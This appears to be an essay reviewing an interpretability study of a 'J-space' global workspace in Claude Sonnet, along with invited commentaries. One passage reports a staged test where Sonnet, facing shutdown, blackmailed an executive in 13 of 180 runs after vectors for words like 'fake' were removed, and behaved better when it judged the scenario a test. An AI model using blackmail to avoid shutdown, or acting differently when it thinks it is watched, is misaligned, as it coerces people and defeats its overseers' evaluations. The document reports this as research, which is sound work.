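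The theory also predicts that automatic processes won't need the workspace. Sonnet was given a passage in Spanish and asked to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first answer to "French" and the second from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Sonnet still continued the passage in Spanish.

A similar experiment used the length of a line of text. A model needs this to know where to break the line, yet no numbers appeared in the lens's lists when Sonnet continued a passage. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in the line, numbers appeared, and Sonnet answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

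Both experiments show that the model uses the same information in two ways, and that only one of these uses depends on the J-space. They fit the theory well because most people would agree in advance that continuing a text is more automatic than spelling a count. It is less clear how automatic other tasks are. Gurnee and colleagues say that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

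### What survived without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed most of the J-space at once. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. They tried three ranges of layers and tested Sonnet on 14 tasks.

Even with the widest range, performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar, spotting the odd one out and finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when Sonnet wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results.

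Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning. The results also fit a simpler explanation based on how the model had to answer. In most tasks where performance held up, the model chose from a few options or copied words from the prompt, while in most tasks where performance fell, it had to come up with the words itself. Trivia questions and the multiple-choice test both require factual knowledge, yet performance fell only on trivia. Sparing the tokens the model was about to produce doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because a word it was preparing for later in the sentence would not be spared. The maths result does favour the researchers' account, because writing out a solution requires producing more words.

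A more selective removal affected whether Claude Sonnet attempted blackmail in a staged scenario. The model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet read the emails. Without intervention, Sonnet stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. With the vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake" and "simulation" removed, it identified the scenario as a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The comparison was with no removal, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general. But the experiment shows how a readout can suggest a cause of behaviour for researchers to test.

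### Capacity, broadcast and ignition

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but many of them name parts of the same idea, so this number can't be compared directly with how many things people can hold in mind. When Sonnet read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 were present after Sonnet had read the first few, including those it had not reached yet. The J-space apparently held the category rather than the list. When the list changed to colours, the animals soon disappeared from the J-space.

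The theory also predicts that contents compete for space. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while keeping two things in mind. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared together 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared together only 9% of the time, against 29% expected by chance, and the answer appeared anywhere in the response in 72% of runs instead of 95%. So contents compete somewhat when the model has to calculate, but very little when it only has to hold two ideas.

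Broadcast is harder to test because a transformer's layers and attention already spread information widely. A test has to check whether the model treats the J-space differently from other directions. The researchers found that the next layer's processing step amplified J-lens vectors up to ten times as strongly as random directions, but treated the output directions of individual neurons much like random ones.

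However, the lens selects directions with a strong average effect on the end of the network, so one would expect the layers in between to amplify them. A fairer control would take random directions at the end of the network and trace them back through the same Jacobian. If the next layer amplified those just as much, the tenfold figure would result from the method rather than anything special about words.

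The results for attention are stronger. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention components, called heads, that best relayed J-lens vectors. The model then reported a planted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads in the same layers didn't lower this rate. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

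To test for ignition, the researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the blend, so a mixture of 60% France and 40% China stayed a mixture. From about layer 38, where readable contents first appear in the J-space, the activations settled on one country or the other. With an even blend, they settled on different countries in different sentences.

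This looks like ignition, but activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later and less sharply. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who had earlier found the same kind of sharp boundaries in middle layers. Deep networks may commonly have such boundaries whether or not they have a workspace.

### The commentaries

Anthropic published invited commentaries from several outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the first, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They accept most of the correspondences with global workspace theory: J-space contents are reportable, limited in number, widely broadcast and available for many uses, and deliberate reasoning depends on them while automatic processing does not.

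They also list differences. Their first draft said nobody had yet shown ignition in the J-space and that its capacity seemed too high. They believe the brain's workspace has its own type of neuron, while the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Claude has no activity that sustains itself without input, although they grant that successive layers and the tokens a model writes and reads back may partly make up for this. It also lacks a body and any lasting memory of its conversations.

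Dehaene and Naccache are well placed to judge whether global workspace theory fits Claude, but they are not neutral, since a workspace in Claude would be a success for their own theory. In late May and early June 2026, they also exchanged drafts with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research at Anthropic. They disclose the exchange and mark the passages they added in response to new results. Dehaene also discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft. The exchange made the commentary less independent but improved the research, because they proposed tests from human psychology that the theory could have failed.

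In one of these tests, people must avoid an obvious response, which is thought to require conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues adapted it with sentences such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers barely affected its ability to say "France" when it should. But when it had to avoid saying "France", it failed about five times as often. Removing the vector for another country had a much smaller effect.

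The other test comes from experiments on conditioning, in which people and animals learn that one signal predicts another. If there is a gap of a second or two between the signals, learning seems to require awareness. Lindsey proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last (for example, "violin" always leads to "river"), with a varying number of words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing the J-space impairs the model when there is a long gap but not when there is none. This is a surprising prediction for a transformer, which can use attention to retrieve information directly from "violin". But a long gap may make the task harder, so the experiment needs a comparison with an equally hard task that has no gap.

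The other invited commentators were Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, and Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. That matters because outsiders cannot examine Claude's activations. Anthropic has also released the lens code and its experimental prompts, so others can repeat the tests on public models.

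None of this settles whether Claude experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed, while others think that a system could have a workspace and feel nothing. Suppressing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences. The result may therefore be better evidence about how Claude writes than about whether it feels anything.

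### Whether the theory explains the results

The properties that Gurnee and colleagues looked for were in the literature long before Claude existed, so nobody chose them to fit the data. However, some of the results confirm the theory more strongly than others. The method builds in the link with verbal report, and the transformer's design provides much of the broadcasting. But the lens does not require that the concepts it finds carry the intermediate steps of a calculation, or that a model need the idea of France to avoid mentioning it.

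The "France" result also counts against the simplest rival explanation, that J-lens vectors only make the model more likely to output certain words. If that were all they did, removing the "France" vector would have made the model less likely to output "France" in both tasks.

A more serious rival explanation is that Claude's middle layers use a common code for concepts, which is close to its vocabulary because the model ultimately has to produce words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest something like this to explain why the workspace is verbal. Such a code would account for the results on report, reasoning and reuse. It would also explain why Sonnet kept writing in Spanish after the swap, if the swap changed only the concept that goes with the word "Spanish" and not whatever makes the model write in it. This explanation doesn't require different contents to compete for a limited space or to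 enter it suddenly.

Competition and sudden entry would therefore favour global workspace theory over a common code, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Two concepts can share the J-space with little competition, and activations outside it also settle suddenly on one interpretation. Other theories of consciousness are even harder to tell apart here. In higher-order theories, for example, a mental state is conscious if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. The lens listed "damn" and words about failure when Sonnet was told not to think about something. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself may have caused those words, rather than the model's failure to follow it.

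Researchers could test the common code against the workspace by looking for contents that have no words. The theory allows a workspace to hold an image or a planned movement, and Gurnee and colleagues predict that models which generate pictures could develop a visual part. The J-lens can't find that part because it only detects contents that correspond to tokens. Researchers would have to start from another property, such as reuse across many tasks, then check whether the representations they found were also limited in number and open to deliberate control.

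The study explains some of Claude's answers in the sense that Kaplan and Craver require. For the question about web-spinning animals, a named state inside the network represents the spider, and changing that state changes the answer as the theory predicts. But the explanation has large gaps. When the researchers traced influences between J-lens vectors in the arithmetic problem, most of the influence on the answer came from activity outside the J-space. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The theory attributes entry into the brain's workspace to competition and amplification among neurons, but nobody has yet identified a corresponding mechanism in Claude.
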